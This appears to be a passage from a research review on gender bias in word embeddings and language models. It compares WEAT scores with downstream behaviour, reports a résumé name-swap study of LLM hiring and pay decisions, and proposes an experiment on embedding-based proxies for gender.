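Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the earlier study had often compared two different biases. WEAT measured whether words for careers, mathematics and science lay closer to male words, while the pronoun test was about jobs such as physician and secretary. Katô and Miyao instead used the pronoun test's job words in WEAT. They made 45 embeddings with varying amounts of bias and calculated rank correlations.

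| Behaviour and embedding | WEAT with matched words | WEAT with the earlier lists |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, word2vec | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.16 to 0.11 |
| Pronouns, FastText | 0.88 to 0.91 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
| Hate speech and gender, word2vec | −0.11 to 0.33 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Hate speech and gender, FastText | −0.14 to 0.21 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

With matched words, WEAT predicted the pronoun gap very well. It still did not predict the hate speech gap, perhaps because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech.

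Katô and Miyao, however, used the matched words both to measure bias and to make the embeddings more or less biased. With the matched words, they moved job words directly toward or away from "he" and "she", whereas with the earlier lists they moved words about careers, mathematics and the arts. The earlier lists may have failed because WEAT measured the wrong words or because the changes barely affected the words that mattered for pronouns. Measuring one set of embeddings with both lists would distinguish between these explanations. The high correlations also come from deliberately altered embeddings, so they may not show which of two ordinary embeddings would make a fairer system.

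*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that results for language models also depend on the test material. An internal measure of gender information correlated strongly with several measures of behaviour when both used the same data set, but the squared correlation was only 0.025 when the internal measure used a different one. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports that researchers increasingly treat bias as a set of measurements that depend on context.

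An embedding measure can also fail to predict a system's behaviour because other parts of the system matter more. Zhao and colleagues tested a program that resolves pronouns using ELMo and GloVe vectors. On sentences without grammatical clues, it scored 29.6 points higher when the pronoun fitted the stereotype than when it contradicted it. They then retrained the program with a gender-swapped copy of its training examples added, a method that also replaces the GloVe vectors with hard-debiased ones. The gap shrank to 1.0 point, although the ELMo vectors were unchanged. Without the extra training examples, averaging each word's ELMo vector with its vector in a gender-swapped version of the sentence reduced the gap only to 11.1 points at best.

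None of these studies tests whether clusters predict behaviour, because they use WEAT, which measures closeness to gendered words rather than clustering. In a footnote, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues predict that hard debiasing and gender-neutral GloVe, which leave a word's neighbour clusters in place, would improve WEAT scores without changing a system's behaviour. They did not test this, and Du and Joseph's coreference results are evidence against it, since both methods narrowed the pronoun gap.

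Geometry affects behaviour most directly in search, where an engine may rank documents by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the query's, with no further training to correct or ignore a gender association. Even so, debiasing the word vectors removed only a small part of the gender match that Fabris and colleagues measured between queries and documents. Rakivnenko and colleagues found that gender scores for single words are also an unreliable guide to newer text embedding models. For a recruiter's search, a better test would be to rank the same CV under different names and count how many places it moves.

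### Measuring hiring decisions directly

Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, measured the behaviour of seven language models without looking inside them. They gave each model the same 120 résumés under different names and asked separately how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and how much to pay them. One version used typically male or female names, and another used gender-neutral names followed by "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)".

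Across all the models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, and the models generally rated them as more qualified. But all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay. The pay gap averaged under 3 cents on the dollar across industries and was largest in consulting, at 11 cents. Asking the models to be fair or to explain their reasoning did not consistently reduce the differences, but asking for explanations made them hire up to 40% fewer candidates.

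The models favoured women in one decision and men in another, which would have been hard to predict from an embedding. If engineering words lean male, a reader might expect a model to prefer men for engineering jobs. But a single gender score for a word or a name cannot show which decision it will affect, or in which direction.

The study grew out of a 2024 thesis, and the models it tested, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are now several generations old. Its summary measure of bias is 1 minus a p-value, so with about 180,000 answers per model, even a tiny difference can score close to the maximum. The hiring rates and pay gaps are easier to interpret.

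Swapping the name or pronouns on a résumé also cannot show whether a model scores résumés lower for other words that are more common in women's résumés, because the two versions are otherwise identical.

### The proxy argument

Gonen and Goldberg worry about gendered groups because of those other words. A program trained on biased hiring records could learn to use them as proxies for gender and count them against applicants.

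A program does not need an embedding to do this. It could learn from the records alone that applicants who mention softball were often rejected. An embedding adds the ability to apply the lesson to words that never appeared in the records. Suppose a program scores a word by multiplying its vector $x$ by a set of weights $\theta$:

$$f(x) = \theta \cdot x$$

If a rejected application contains the word $w$, a simple training step subtracts a small multiple of its vector from the weights. With $\eta$ for the size of the step, the score of any other word $v$ then changes by

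$$\Delta f(v) = -\eta\, (w \cdot v)$$

When the vectors have length 1, $w \cdot v$ is the cosine similarity of the two words. A penalty for "softball" therefore spreads to other words in proportion to their similarity to it. Hard debiasing changes most of these similarities very little, so the penalty still spreads almost as much.

The risk that a hiring program will learn this penalty is the strongest reason to care about the groups, whether they reflect stereotypes or staffing. But the program will use gender only if gender helps predict the decisions it trains on. The classifiers of Gonen and Goldberg and of Basta and colleagues, by contrast, recovered gender after being trained on gender labels. In the pronoun experiment by Zhao and colleagues, balanced training examples made gender much less useful for prediction, and the gap almost disappeared even though the ELMo vectors still carried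 gender.

An experiment could test the whole argument:

1. Create hiring records in which the applicants' skills are known and the decisions favour men by a known amount.
2. Remove names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender.
3. Train one screening program that treats every word as unrelated to the others, one that uses an ordinary embedding, and one that uses an embedding whose gendered groups have been broken up.
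4. Score pairs of CVs that differ only in a word unrelated to the job, such as "softball" or "football", and keep these words out of the training records.
5. Repeat the training several times, and add a control embedding from which the researchers have removed the same number of random directions.

If the argument about the groups is correct, the program with the ordinary embedding should give lower scores to the CVs with female-associated words, even though those words were not in its training data, while the program that treats words as unrelated should not. Breaking up the groups should shrink the difference in scores, but removing random directions should not. If the difference remained after the groups were broken up, the program would have to be using gender information that the clusters do not show, like the information that classifiers still recovered after Cluster-Debias.

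The test words need to be irrelevant to the job because many proxies for gender also describe relevant experience. "Ward" and "midwifery" are more common in women's CVs, but a hospital hiring nurses has good reason to favour CVs that contain them. A program that ignored every word associated with women would treat applicants with this experience worse.
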